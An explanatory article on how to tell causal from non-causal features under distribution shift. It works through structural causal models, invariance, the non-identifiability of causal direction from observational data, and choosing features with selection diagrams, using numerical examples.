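# Telling causal from non-causal features under distribution shift, and why it takes knowledge of how the data arose

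## Causes, effects and what changes between datasets

A predictor is a rule that estimates an unknown outcome, Y, from measurable quantities called features. Examples include a doctor's risk score and a neural network that labels photographs. People usually fit a predictor to past cases with known outcomes, then apply it to new ones. If the new cases come from another hospital, year or kind of camera, the relationship between features and outcome may change. Statisticians call this distribution shift.

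A feature can correlate with an outcome because it causes the outcome, results from it, or shares a cause with it, or only because of how the data were collected. A fitted rule uses any such feature that lowers its error. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a case from Zech and colleagues (2018), who trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The network had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient, in the corner of the image. Its position varied slightly between hospitals, so it indicated how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients, even though the token has nothing to do with their lungs. At a fourth hospital, the token's position could be uninformative or misleading.

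### Equations, arrows and interventions

Discussing such cases precisely requires a description of how the data arose. A structural causal model has one equation per variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill, leaving out the noise. The gas level equals the knob setting times whether the gas is on; the flame equals the gas level times whether someone presses the igniter; how well the meat cooks equals the flame times whether there is meat on the grill. Drawing an arrow from every variable on the right of an equation to the one on the left gives a directed acyclic graph, where "acyclic" means that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself.

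A causal feature, in the strict sense, is a parent of Y, meaning a variable with an arrow into Y. Whether a variable is a parent depends on which other variables are in the model. For example, the knob affects the flame through the gas level, but if the model leaves out the gas level, the knob becomes a parent of the flame.

These structural equations show which variable is the cause, but probabilities don't. Cho (2024) notes in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* that Bayes' rule converts any distribution of A given B into one of B given A, so the probabilities alone don't show whether A or B is the cause. For example, pushing a book harder changes where it ends up on the desk, but moving the book doesn't change how hard it was pushed.

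An intervention changes the equation of one or more variables and leaves the other equations unchanged. If someone holds a grill's flame low without touching the knob, they replace the flame equation with "flame = low". The meat comes out rare, and the knob stays where it was. Besides fixing a variable at one value, an intervention can change a coefficient or make a measuring instrument noisier.

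The graph also determines which variables carry information about which others, by a rule called d-separation. It builds on three small patterns:

- Chain, A → B → C: A and C are dependent, but independent given B.
- Fork, A ← B → C: A and C are dependent through their common cause, but independent given B.
- Collider, A → B ← C: A and C are independent, but become dependent given B or anything B influences.

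Two variables are d-separated, given a set of known variables, if every path between them contains a blocked pattern of this kind. The collider is the pattern that surprises people. The gas level and the igniter may be unrelated, but anyone who knows that the grill is cold and the igniter was on can conclude that the gas was off.

### The assumption that the other mechanisms stay put

The definition of an intervention makes the strong assumption that one mechanism changes and the rest do not. This assumption is usually called modularity, though economists since Haavelmo in 1944 have also called it autonomy. It matters for prediction because of a result that *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) proves for linear models. Suppose the data come from several environments, each a setting (such as a hospital, a year or a laboratory condition) in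 which data follow one distribution. If the environments differ only by interventions on variables other than Y, then the distribution of Y given its parents is the same in every environment, because the equation for Y and the distribution of its noise stay the same and the noise is independent of the parents.

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) adds the conjecture, called sparse mechanism shift, that a small change in a distribution usually comes from a change in only a few mechanisms. Even if this is usually true, it could be wrong in any particular case.

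Modularity could also fail. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) splits it into two assumptions, that the mechanisms are separate modules and that those an intervention does not target stay the same, and recommends treating modularity as an approximation. Parts of a system adapt to one another. Suppose a hospital introduces a better blood test. The intervention targets only the mechanism behind the test result, but doctors who trust the new test may start treatment earlier, which changes the course of the disease. The mechanism for Y then changes even though the intervention did not target it, and no amount of data from before the new test could have shown that it would.

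### Training in one setting, predicting in another

Most machine learning fits predictors by empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss on the training data. As Cho explains, the justification assumes that new cases are independent draws from the same distribution as the training data. If so, the training error approximates the error on new cases when there is enough data, and a held-out portion of the data provides a check. Under this assumption, there is no reason to ask which variables cause which.

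If it is wrong, there can be no general guarantee at all. Cho's demonstration takes an outcome that is either 0 or 1 and imagines a test setting in which the probabilities of the two are swapped for every input. Whatever a learner gains on the training distribution it then loses on the test distribution, and the only protection is to learn nothing. So an analyst has to say which changes the predictor should withstand. The collection of test distributions that this picks out is the shift set. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, score a predictor f by its worst case over such a collection,

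R(f) = max over environments e of the average loss of f in e,

where e ranges over all environments of interest, including ones nobody has observed.

One could define the shift set by distance, as all distributions whose divergence from the training distribution is below some cut-off. Cho objects that the choice of divergence and cut-off has no grounding in the problem. The alternative is to define the set by mechanisms, specifying which equations may change and which may not. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) uses "shift set" differently, for the set of variables, rather than distributions, whose mechanisms differ between two settings.

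### One cause, one effect

A three-variable model is enough to show what is at stake. All variables have mean zero. X1 has variance 1, and

Y = X1 + U,
X2 = cY + V,

where the noise terms U and V have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of X1. The graph is the chain X1 → Y → X2. For concreteness, let X1 be a worker's exposure to dust, Y the damage to the lungs, and X2 the reading of a breathing test. In the hospital that supplies the training data, c = 1.

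Least squares on both features gives the predictor 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2. Substituting the equations gives an error of 0.5U − 0.5V, which is uncorrelated with both X1 and X2, as a least-squares error must be. Its variance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The predictor that uses X1 alone has error U, with variance 1. Adding the test reading therefore halves the mean squared error, and held-out data from the same hospital will show the same improvement.

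Suppose another hospital's machine reports on a reversed scale, so that c = −1. The exposure and the disease arise as before, but X2 is now −Y + V. The exposure cancels out of the same two-feature predictor, which gives −0.5U + 0.5V and misses Y by X1 + 1.5U − 0.5V. Its mean squared error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5. The predictor X1 still misses by U, so its mean squared error is still 1.

| Predictor | Mean squared error at c = 1 | Mean squared error at c = −1 |
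|---|---|---|
| 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 (best fit at c = 1) | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 X2 (best fit with X2 alone at c = 1) | 0.67 | 6 |
| 0.5 X1 − 0.5 X2 (best fit at c = −1) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 (always guess the average) | 2 | 2 |

At the second hospital the two-feature predictor does worse than a guess that ignores the patient. The fourth row shows that the test reading is just as informative there as in training, but the predictor gives it the wrong weight. For a general c the best weights are 1/(1 + c²) on X1 and c/(1 + c²) on X2, so at c = 2 they would be 0.2 and 0.4. The weight on X1 also changes with c, even though X1 is a cause of Y and its effect on Y never changes, because its coefficient in a regression depends on what else is in the regression.

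The failure gets worse as the effect becomes a better measurement of the outcome. Gershman Lab's *Generalization, geometry, and causality*, a textbook chapter, works out the weights for the same cause–outcome–effect chain with arbitrary noise levels. As the noise in the effect shrinks to zero, the weight on the effect goes to 1 and the weight on the cause goes to 0. With the numbers used here, a noiseless test would make the predictor equal to X2, with no training error. If the sign of the relationship between Y and X2 then flipped, the predictor would output −Y, giving a mean squared error of 8.

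Arjovsky and colleagues use nearly the same model, with c = 1 and a common variance σ² for X1 and for the noise in Y. Their weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect, which match 0.5 and 0.5 at σ² = 1. In their two training environments σ² is 10 and 20, so the effect's weight is about 0.91 and 0.95. They allow much harsher shifts than a flipped sign, since any equation can replace the one for X2, including one that sets X2 to a million. Under these shifts, only the rule "predict X1" has a finite worst-case error.

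The example also shows what a sparse change is. Factoring the joint distribution along the arrows gives P(X1) · P(Y given X1) · P(X2 given Y), and a change in c affects only the last factor. The same distribution also equals P(X2) · P(X1 given X2) · P(Y given X1 and X2), but changing c from 1 to 2 changes all three of these factors.

Using X1 alone is not always the right choice. If c stays at 1, dropping X2 doubles the error with no benefit. If c may be 1 or −1, no linear predictor has a lower worst-case error than X1. If c changes only slightly or rarely, the choice depends on the point at which the two predictors have equal error.

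### Causal, invariant, predictive

A feature can cause Y, have the same relation to Y everywhere, or predict Y well. People often conflate these three properties, but each can occur without the others. In the example, X1 causes Y and has a stable relation to it, X2 does neither, and the two together predict Y best at c = 1. "Causal" and "stable" are not synonyms, even though they apply to the same feature here.

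A set of features S is invariant across a given list of environments if the distribution of Y given S is the same in all of them. Some work, such as that of Arjovsky and colleagues, requires only that the average of Y given S be the same. They let the noise in Y vary between environments, so the spread of Y around X1 changes but the average of Y given X1 does not.

The relation between a cause and the outcome Y is not always invariant. Peters and colleagues point out that invariance is guaranteed for the complete set of Y's parents, meaning its direct causes. If one is left out, or an indirect cause replaces a direct one, the relation may shift with the environment. The guarantee also fails when something acts on Y itself. A chapter from Gershman Lab contains an example of this, though perhaps not an intended one. Image classifiers tend to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and the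 chapter represents the situation as pasture → presence of a cow → appearance of a cow in the photograph. A farmer who leads the cow back to its stable intervenes on its presence and leaves a pasture without a cow. The background is then an unreliable feature for a classifier that has to report whether a cow is there, even though it is the cause of the outcome. The classifier should rely instead on the animal's shape in the picture, which is an effect. Predicting a cause from its effects is called anticausal prediction, and much of image recognition and medical diagnosis has that form. Arjovsky and colleagues instead attribute the correlation between grass and cows to selection bias in who photographs what, and the pictures are compatible with either account.

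Features can also be invariant without being causes. In the chain X1 → Y → X2, if only the distribution of X1 changes, X1 and X2 together form an invariant set, even though X2 is an effect of Y. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) builds a model in which invariant features are effects. A label y, which is +1 or −1 with fixed probability, generates two groups of features. Given the label, the first group has the same distribution in every environment, while the second has a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The first group is therefore stable even though y causes it. Rosenfeld et al. remark that the arrow between y and this group could as easily run the other way, because the causal directions are "a priori indistinguishable".

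Their argument depends partly on the label probability staying fixed. If it changes, the prediction from a symptom to Y can change too, even when the mechanism from Y to the symptom is stable. Cho describes a classifier that learns to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms in the winter of 2021, when the disease was rampant, and goes into use in the winter of 2024, when it was much rarer. Even if the disease produces a cough exactly as before, the chance that a cough means COVID-19 has fallen, and the classifier will overestimate it.

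Bell and Wang give an example in which neither the feature nor the outcome causes the other. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Moonlight does not cause the tides, but a model that predicted tides from it might do reasonably well, and would continue to.

Invariance can also be easy to satisfy. If all environments are identical, no variation exists to reveal an unstable relation, and Peters and colleagues note that with jointly Gaussian variables every subset of the features then passes. Arjovsky and colleagues mention the set containing no features. The average of Y may well be the same in every environment, but a predictor that always guesses that average is of little use. It is the last row of the table, with an error of 2 in every environment.

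Finally, a cause may not predict its effect at all, as in this example adapted from Cho. Let Z have variance 1, let X be 0.2Z plus enough independent noise to give X variance 1, and let Y be 0.1X − 0.5Z plus noise. X raises Y by 0.1 per unit. But X and Z tend to be high together, and the higher Z lowers Y by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 per unit of X. The two effects cancel, so X and Y alone show no correlation. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence in the coefficients, so this is a limiting case, but near-cancellation requires a much less exact one.

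### The trouble with "spurious"

Much of the literature calls the features to avoid "spurious", but the word has no agreed meaning. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject in machine learning, defines it as one that is coincidental or due to a third variable that affects both correlated variables. Neither definition fits X2 in the example, because lung damage produces the test reading, so the correlation is causal. X2 is non-causal only in the sense that it does not cause Y.

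Rosenfeld and colleagues note in a footnote that recent work has broadened "spurious" to cover any feature that correlates with the label without causing it. They avoid the term, because a correlation is not spurious if the label causes the feature. *Spawrious* (2023), a set of test images for measuring reliance on backgrounds, avoids the problem by considering only features that neither cause the class nor result from it. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious, whatever the direction of causation, when "we do not expect it to hold in the future" as it held in the past. By this definition, X2 is spurious if c is going to change and harmless otherwise.

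This last usage is the most common in machine-learning papers. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers and found that 44 per cent explained spuriousness by failure to generalise, 36 per cent by irrelevance to the task, and about 4 per cent (12 papers) in causal terms. A paper could fall under several headings. They also found that authors rarely specify which distributions a correlation should generalise to. This omission is serious because any correlation breaks down on some distribution.

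Both ideas can be combined by defining a spurious feature as a non-causal feature whose relation to Y can change between the settings of interest. Whether a feature is spurious then depends on a causal graph and a shift set, and the training data contains neither. The records of the dust-exposed workers, for example, all come from a hospital where c = 1. They would look the same whether every other hospital used the same scale or half of them had it reversed. The better predictor is 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 in the first case and X1 in the second, so an analyst needs to know something besides the training data to choose between them.

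## Why the data alone cannot say which features are causal

In the dust example, we knew the equations and were unsure only of the shift set. An analyst with only hospital records knows neither. In general, the analyst can't determine the direction of the arrows from the records, however many there are. An example with two variables shows why.

Assume all variables in this example are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with mean zero. Suppose first that X causes Y. Let X have variance 1 and let Y = X + N, where the noise N has variance 1 and is independent of X. Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1. Suppose instead that Y causes X. Let Y have variance 2 and let X = Y/2 + M, where the noise M has variance 1/2 and is independent of Y. X then has variance 2/4 + 1/2 = 1, and the covariance is 2/2 = 1, as before. Means, variances and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution,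 so both processes produce data with the same distribution. A hidden common cause H can produce it too. Let H have variance 2/3, and let X = H + A and Y = 1.5H + B, where the noises A and B have variances 1/3 and 1/2 and are independent of H and each other.

In all three cases the best prediction of Y from X is X itself, with a mean squared error of 1. If X causes Y, no intervention on X can change that error. If Y causes X, and a new instrument reverses the scale so that X = −Y/2 + M, the same predictor misses by 1.5Y − M. Its mean squared error is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, compared with 2 for always guessing the average of Y.

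Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. The direction of the arrow between X and Y is not identifiable here because all three processes produce the same distribution. More records would give a more exact estimate of that distribution but would not determine the direction.

### Two processes behind one table

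*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to the practical problem. It has two candidate features and pools data from two environments, with no record of which environment each case came from. All variables are 0 or 1.

In process one, X1 is a fair coin toss. Y copies X1 with probability 0.75 and otherwise takes the opposite value. X2 then copies Y, with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second. So X1 causes Y, and X2 is an effect of Y whose reliability varies between environments.

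Process two reverses the causal order. X2 is the coin toss, Y copies X2 with probability 0.85, and X1 copies Y with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second. Each environment supplies half the cases.

| Pattern | Process one, env. 1 | Process one, env. 2 | Process two, env. 1 | Process two, env. 2 | Pooled, either process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 both equal Y | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.68 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
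| Only X1 equals Y | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only X2 equals Y | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.17 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither equals Y | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

Each entry is a product of two probabilities. In process one, both features match Y with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 in the first environment and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 in the second, which average to 0.6375. In process two, the probabilities are 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, which have the same average. The other rows work the same way, and each pattern splits evenly between Y = 0 and Y = 1, so the pooled distributions are identical.

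The best rule on the pooled data is to predict that Y equals X2, which is correct in 85 per cent of cases. When the features agree, they are usually right, and when they disagree, X2 is right more often than X1 (0.2125 against 0.1125). If the effect matched Y only 10 per cent of the time in a new environment, this rule would still be correct 85 per cent of the time under process two, but only 10 per cent under process one. Predicting with X1 instead would be correct 75 per cent of the time under process one and 10 per cent under process two, while a coin toss would be correct 50 per cent of the time under either.

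Environment labels distinguish the two processes by revealing changes that pooling averages out. Under process one, X1 matches Y in 75 per cent of cases in both environments, while X2's match rate rises from 80 to 90 per cent. Under process two, X2 matches Y in 85 per cent of cases in both environments, while X1's match rate falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

The labels show which feature is stable, but not which is causal. Suppose Y were the coin toss and both features copied it, X1 with probability 0.75 in both environments and X2 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.9 in the other. The two columns for process one would be the same, but X1 would now be an effect of Y. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that, in general, the full set of Y's parents may not be the only invariant set. Without further assumptions, some of the parents alone may also be invariant, and so may sets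 that contain effects of Y. Labels also don't help when the environments hardly differ. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) finds that recovery is statistically impossible in that case.

### Swapping the roles in any dataset

The numbers in the table illustrate a general result, Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues, which treats the direct causes of Y as the invariant features. For any distribution of features and label pooled over several environments, apart from degenerate cases, a second process generates the same distribution with a different set of invariant features. That set includes at least one feature that was spurious in the first process.

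The proof is a recipe for building the second process. For one invariant feature Xv and spurious features Xs, it runs as follows:

1. Draw Xs first, from its observed distribution, so that it no longer depends on anything.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into a value of Y, using the inverse of the cumulative distribution of Y given Xs. If the number is 0.3, for example, Y takes the value that marks off the lowest 30 per cent of outcomes among cases with that Xs.
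3. Draw Xv in the same way from its distribution given Y and Xs, with a second random number.

The result has distribution P(Xs) · P(Y given Xs) · P(Xv given Y and Xs), which equals the original joint distribution by the chain rule of probability. Xs now causes Y, and Xv is an effect. If there are several invariant features, we need to swap only one of them and can keep the rest as causes.

Applying the recipe to process one produces process two. X2 becomes the coin toss, Y matches it with probability 0.85, and X1 matches Y with probability 0.75 regardless of X2. The recipe does not include the example's last step, which splits that 0.75 into environments with 0.8 and 0.7. The proof matches only the pooled distribution and does not construct the environments in which the swapped relation would vary.

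The recipe puts no limit on how strange the new equations can be, since an inverse cumulative distribution can be any increasing function, with a different shape for every value of Xs. The theorem therefore applies when the analyst allows any equations at all, and the ways around it start by ruling some out.

### The digits experiment

Lin and colleagues also tested existing learning methods on data from both processes. Colored MNIST, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, consists of images of handwritten digits in red or green. Lin and colleagues describe a version that follows process one, where X1 is the shape of the digit, 0 or 1, and X2 is the colour. They also built a dataset called MCOLOR from process two, where the label follows the colour and the shape is the unreliable effect. In both test sets, the effect matches the label only 10 per cent of the time.

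They compared plain ERM with three other methods. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every environment, and it was the only method given the environment labels. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers the environments from the errors of a first model. LfF (learning from failure) gives extra weight to the cases that a biased model gets wrong. As a reference, they also trained a model with ERM on the causal feature alone.

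| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the causal feature alone | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| IRM with environment labels | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| ERM | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL matches IRM on Colored MNIST without needing environment labels, but its accuracy falls to 17.8 per cent on MCOLOR because it relies on shape in both datasets. ERM relies on colour in both.

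For each of the three methods without labels, training accuracy is nearly the same on the two datasets, to within 1.5 percentage points for EIIL and 0.1 for the other two. It must be similar because the training sets have the same joint distribution of shape, colour and label. Nobody could therefore tell from training accuracy which of the two test results to expect. Averaged over the two test sets, ERM scores 47.3 per cent, LfF 47.7 and EIIL 42.5, all a little below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

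These 2022 results come from a toy problem that the researchers designed to make the point, and they don't show how often real datasets resemble MCOLOR. The age of the methods matters less than usual, because a newer method that sees only the pooled data may do better on one of the two datasets but will then do worse on the other. For example, a system already biased toward predicting digit labels from shape would do well on Colored MNIST and badly on MCOLOR.

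### The same limit in older results

Researchers studying causal graphs encountered this problem long before the experiments with coloured digits. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) call two graphs equivalent if they can produce the same set of distributions as their parameters vary. They show that two directed acyclic graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders A → B ← C in which A and C are not linked. A graph's Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs equivalent to it.

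Process one is the chain X1 → Y → X2, and process two is the chain X2 → Y → X1. These two graphs and the fork X1 ← Y → X2 are equivalent because they have the same two links and no collider. All three imply that X1 and X2 are independent given Y, and imply no other independence.

The data do rule out the collider, the graph in which X1 and X2 both cause Y and nothing else connects them. X1 and X2 would then be independent and agree half the time, but in the pooled table they agree in 67.5 per cent of cases. Of the three remaining graphs, one has X1 as the cause of Y, one has X2, and one has neither.

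An analyst can discard the collider using only the d-separation rule, because that graph implies an independence that the data contradict. Graphs with more arrows are harder to exclude. If X1 and X2 both caused Y and X1 also caused X2, X1 and X2 could still be independent given Y if the effects happened to cancel. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from a numerical accident. Cho's cause that does not predict its effect was one such accident. Peters, Mooij and colleagues (2013), in *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models*, give another, in which two different graphs produce the same Gaussian distribution. A simple case, with all noise variances set to 1, is Y = X + N and Z = Y − X + M. The direct effect of X on Z cancels the effect through Y, so Z equals N + M and is independent of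 X. The same distribution arises if Z is instead a cause of Y, with X and Z independent and of variance 1 and 2, and Y = X + Z/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. An analyst who assumes faithfulness will conclude that Z causes Y, which is wrong if the data came from the first model.

Verma and Pearl cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that, under reasonable assumptions, such exact cancellations have probability zero. With a finite sample, however, a near-cancellation looks the same as an exact one. Some systems, such as thermostats, are also built to balance opposing effects.

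The causal hierarchy theorem is a more general result. Judea Pearl's hierarchy has three levels of question: what one would observe, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits the theorem to Bareinboim and colleagues, who proved that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers on the higher levels. The Gaussian pair, for example, differs on the second level. Setting X to 2 changes the average of Y to 2 in the model where X causes Y, but leaves it at 0 in the model where Y causes X.

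Robust prediction is a second-level problem whenever the shift set consists of interventions, because it requires knowing how a rule fitted to one distribution will perform after somebody changes a mechanism. By the theorem, the original distribution generally does not determine this. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information for one family of models with n variables. Even with infinite observational data, the additional information needed to answer the interventional questions grows in proportion to n².

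It is hard to test whether a given system is one of the rare exceptions. For the step from the second level to the third, Ibeling and Icard (2021) show in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that any assumption that would generally allow someone to infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones is statistically unverifiable, even if the order of the variables in time is known. For the step from the first level to the second, they cite an older result that observational data alone can never determine the model if hidden common causes are allowed.

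Images and text raise a further difficulty because X1 and X2 don't come as separate columns. For an image, the learner receives pixels and must first extract factors such as shape and colour from them. Recovering such factors separately is called disentanglement. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data.

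Locatello and colleagues also construct an alternative set of factors that fits the same data. Suppose two independent factors z1 and z2 generate the images, both standard Gaussian. Then (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and the image generator can be rewritten to take them as inputs. The images stay the same, but a change in either new factor changes both of the old ones. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such mixtures exist for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, including uniform ones, where a plain rotation would not work.

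They also trained more than 12,000 models using six methods and seven datasets. The random seed and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without access to the true factors. This setting differs from that of Lin and colleagues because it has no outcome Y to help, but the evidence has the same kind of gap.

### Why methods without labels can still work

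Methods that don't use environment labels have still improved results on a number of benchmarks, so a reader may wonder how much an impossibility theorem matters. Locatello and colleagues concede a related point about their own theorem, which is that it covers arbitrary generative models, while real ones may have structure that a method can exploit.

Lin and colleagues accept that the successes are real but attribute them to assumptions built into the methods. EIIL, LfF and similar methods need a first model that relies heavily on the spurious feature, so that its mistakes expose that feature. This requires the network to learn the spurious feature first. Another family of methods sorts the cases into clusters and relies on the spurious features differing more between clusters than the causal ones do.

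In the digits experiment, the first assumption holds on Colored MNIST and fails on MCOLOR. In both training sets, colour predicts the label 85 per cent of the time and digit shape 75 per cent, so a first model relies on colour. EIIL then discounts colour in both cases, which is correct on Colored MNIST, where colour is spurious, but wrong on MCOLOR, where colour is the cause.

The assumption that spurious features are easier to learn than causal ones may be reasonable for a particular problem. For example, someone who knows how a set of animal photographs was taken can argue that the photographer's habits made the backgrounds easier to learn than the animals. But that argument relies on knowledge of the data-generating process, which the method appeared not to need. If a benchmark's designers made the spurious feature the easy one, a good score on that benchmark doesn't show whether the same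 is true of the next dataset.

In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) try to state explicitly what is needed to tell the two kinds of feature apart. They classify graphs, such as molecules, in which one part has a stable relation to the label and another part does not. In their example, the stable part mismatches the label in 20 per cent of cases in both environments, while the unstable part mismatches it in 10 per cent of cases in one environment and 30 per cent in the other. When the environments are pooled, each part mismatches the label in 20 per cent of cases, so swapping the two parts would leave the pooled data unchanged.

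They make two assumptions to exclude such cases. Variation sufficiency means that every spurious part changes its relation to the label somewhere in the training environments. Variation consistency means that either the stable part always has the stronger relation to the label or the spurious part always does. They say the second assumption also resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues.

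The assumption alone does not seem enough to tell the two processes apart, because both satisfy it. In both environments, the effect is the stronger signal in process one and the cause is the stronger signal in process two. To choose between the processes, one must also know whether the causal or the spurious signal is stronger, which Chen and colleagues say is usually unknown. Their method adds an assistant model that must be sensitive to the spurious signal, and whoever chooses that model must supply the missing knowledge.

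### What restrictions on the equations can recover

Theorem 1 allows any equations and any noise. Under narrower classes of model, sometimes only one graph fits the data, so observational data can determine causal direction.

In the two-variable example, the reversed equation no longer works if X and N are uniform instead of Gaussian. Suppose Y is still X + N, but X and N are uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, which gives them variance 1 as before. The means, variances and covariance are the same as in the Gaussian case, so a linear regression gives the same result. But if Y is at its maximum of 3.46, X must be 1.73, whereas if Y is 0, X can be anywhere in its range. The spread of X around its predicted value therefore depends on Y, which is impossible under an equation of the form "X = some function of Y, plus independent noise". In the Gaussian case the spread of X is the same for every Y,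 which is why the reversed equation worked there.

Ibeling and Icard cite the general result that observational data determine the whole model if all equations are linear, the noise is non-Gaussian and there are no hidden common causes. Peters, Mooij and colleagues extend the idea to nonlinear relations. They prove that in an additive-noise model, where each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise, the joint distribution identifies the graph under mild conditions. The noise can even be Gaussian if the functions are suitably nonlinear. The linear Gaussian model is the best-known exception, but there are others.

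One of their algorithms, RESIT (regression with subsequent independence test), uses this. With two variables, it regresses each on the other and checks whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. If they are independent in only one of the two regressions, the predictor in that regression is the cause.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) shows that the noise does not have to be able to take every value, as long as its range has no gaps. According to *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), a general additive-noise model is difficult to recover in practice. The paper therefore also considers a simpler class in which the effects of different parents add up.

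All of this assumes that there are no feedback loops and that no hidden variable causes two of the observed ones. The second assumption is hard to justify for hospital records.

Data can provide evidence against the additive-noise assumption but cannot fully confirm it. If the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions, the additive-noise model fits neither direction. When one direction does fit, the construction in Theorem 1 still gives an equation for the opposite direction that reproduces the data equally well, though the noise enters in a more complicated way. Preferring the additive model is a judgement about how such systems usually work, and an engineer or a physician may have good grounds for it.

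Restrictions of this kind would not have helped with the digits example. In both processes, each variable copies its neighbour except for an independent random flip. The same description holds in reverse, so this is a binary counterpart of the linear Gaussian case. Only information from outside the pooled table can help here, such as a record of which environment each case came from. Such records can also replace assumptions about noise. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) proves that two auxiliary environments are enough to recover the graph for any invertible equations, provided the environments differ enough.

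## Choosing measured variables when the causal graph is known

Suppose an analyst knows, from outside the data, the causal graph and which mechanisms may differ between the training setting and later ones. If the data are tabular, so that each column is a meaningful variable, the analyst can choose the features in four steps.

1. Draw the graph of Y, the measured features and any hidden variable that affects two or more of them.
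2. Add a node E for the environment, with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism may change.
3. Accept a set S of measured features if S d-separates E from Y.
4. Among the accepted sets, use the one with the lowest error on held-out training data.

The arrows out of E represent the shift set. If a set S passes step 3, Y is independent of E given S, so the distribution of Y given S is the same in every environment that the graph allows, and S is an invariant set. A set that fails the test can still be invariant by numerical coincidence.

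*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) calls a graph with such additions a selection diagram. It uses one extra node per changeable mechanism, which gives the same answers as a single E with several arrows. Selection diagrams come from research on experiments, where *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) uses them to decide whether an effect measured in one population carries over to another.

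It matters where the arrows from E point. Two populations may differ in some variable Z because their ages differ, or because Z depends on age differently in each. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) uses a different diagram for each case.

### A worked example

Adding a symptom turns the dust example into a small medical graph. X1 is exposure to dust (the risk factor), Y is lung damage (the disease), and X2 = cY + V is the reading of the hospital's breathing test. The new variable, X3 = Y + W, is breathlessness (the symptom), where W is independent noise of variance 1. Hospitals differ in how dusty their patients' jobs are and in the scale of their breathing tests, so E has arrows into X1 and X2. It has no arrows into Y or X3 because the analyst believes that dust damages lungs, and lung damage makes people breathless, in the same way at every hospital.

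Two paths connect E and Y. The path E → X1 → Y is a chain, so it is open unless S contains X1. The path E → X2 ← Y has a collider, so it is closed unless S contains X2. S therefore blocks both paths if it contains X1 but not X2.

The table gives the mean squared error of a least-squares predictor trained at hospital A, where c = 1 and X1 has variance 1. At hospital B, c = −1 and X1 has variance 4.

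| Features used | Passes? | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 2 | 5 |
| X1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | No | 0.67 | 14.33 |
| X3 | No | 0.67 | 1 |
| X1, X2 | No | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| X1, X3 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X2, X3 | No | 0.4 | 5.32 |
| X1, X2, X3 | No | 0.33 | 3 |

An analyst who looked only at held-out data from hospital A would choose all three features. The graph supports using only X1 and X3, which gives slightly lower accuracy at A but loses none at B. X3 fails on its own, even though E does not act directly on the symptom, because serious lung damage is more common at B. The same breathlessness therefore indicates more damage there, and a predictor must also use exposure to account for this.

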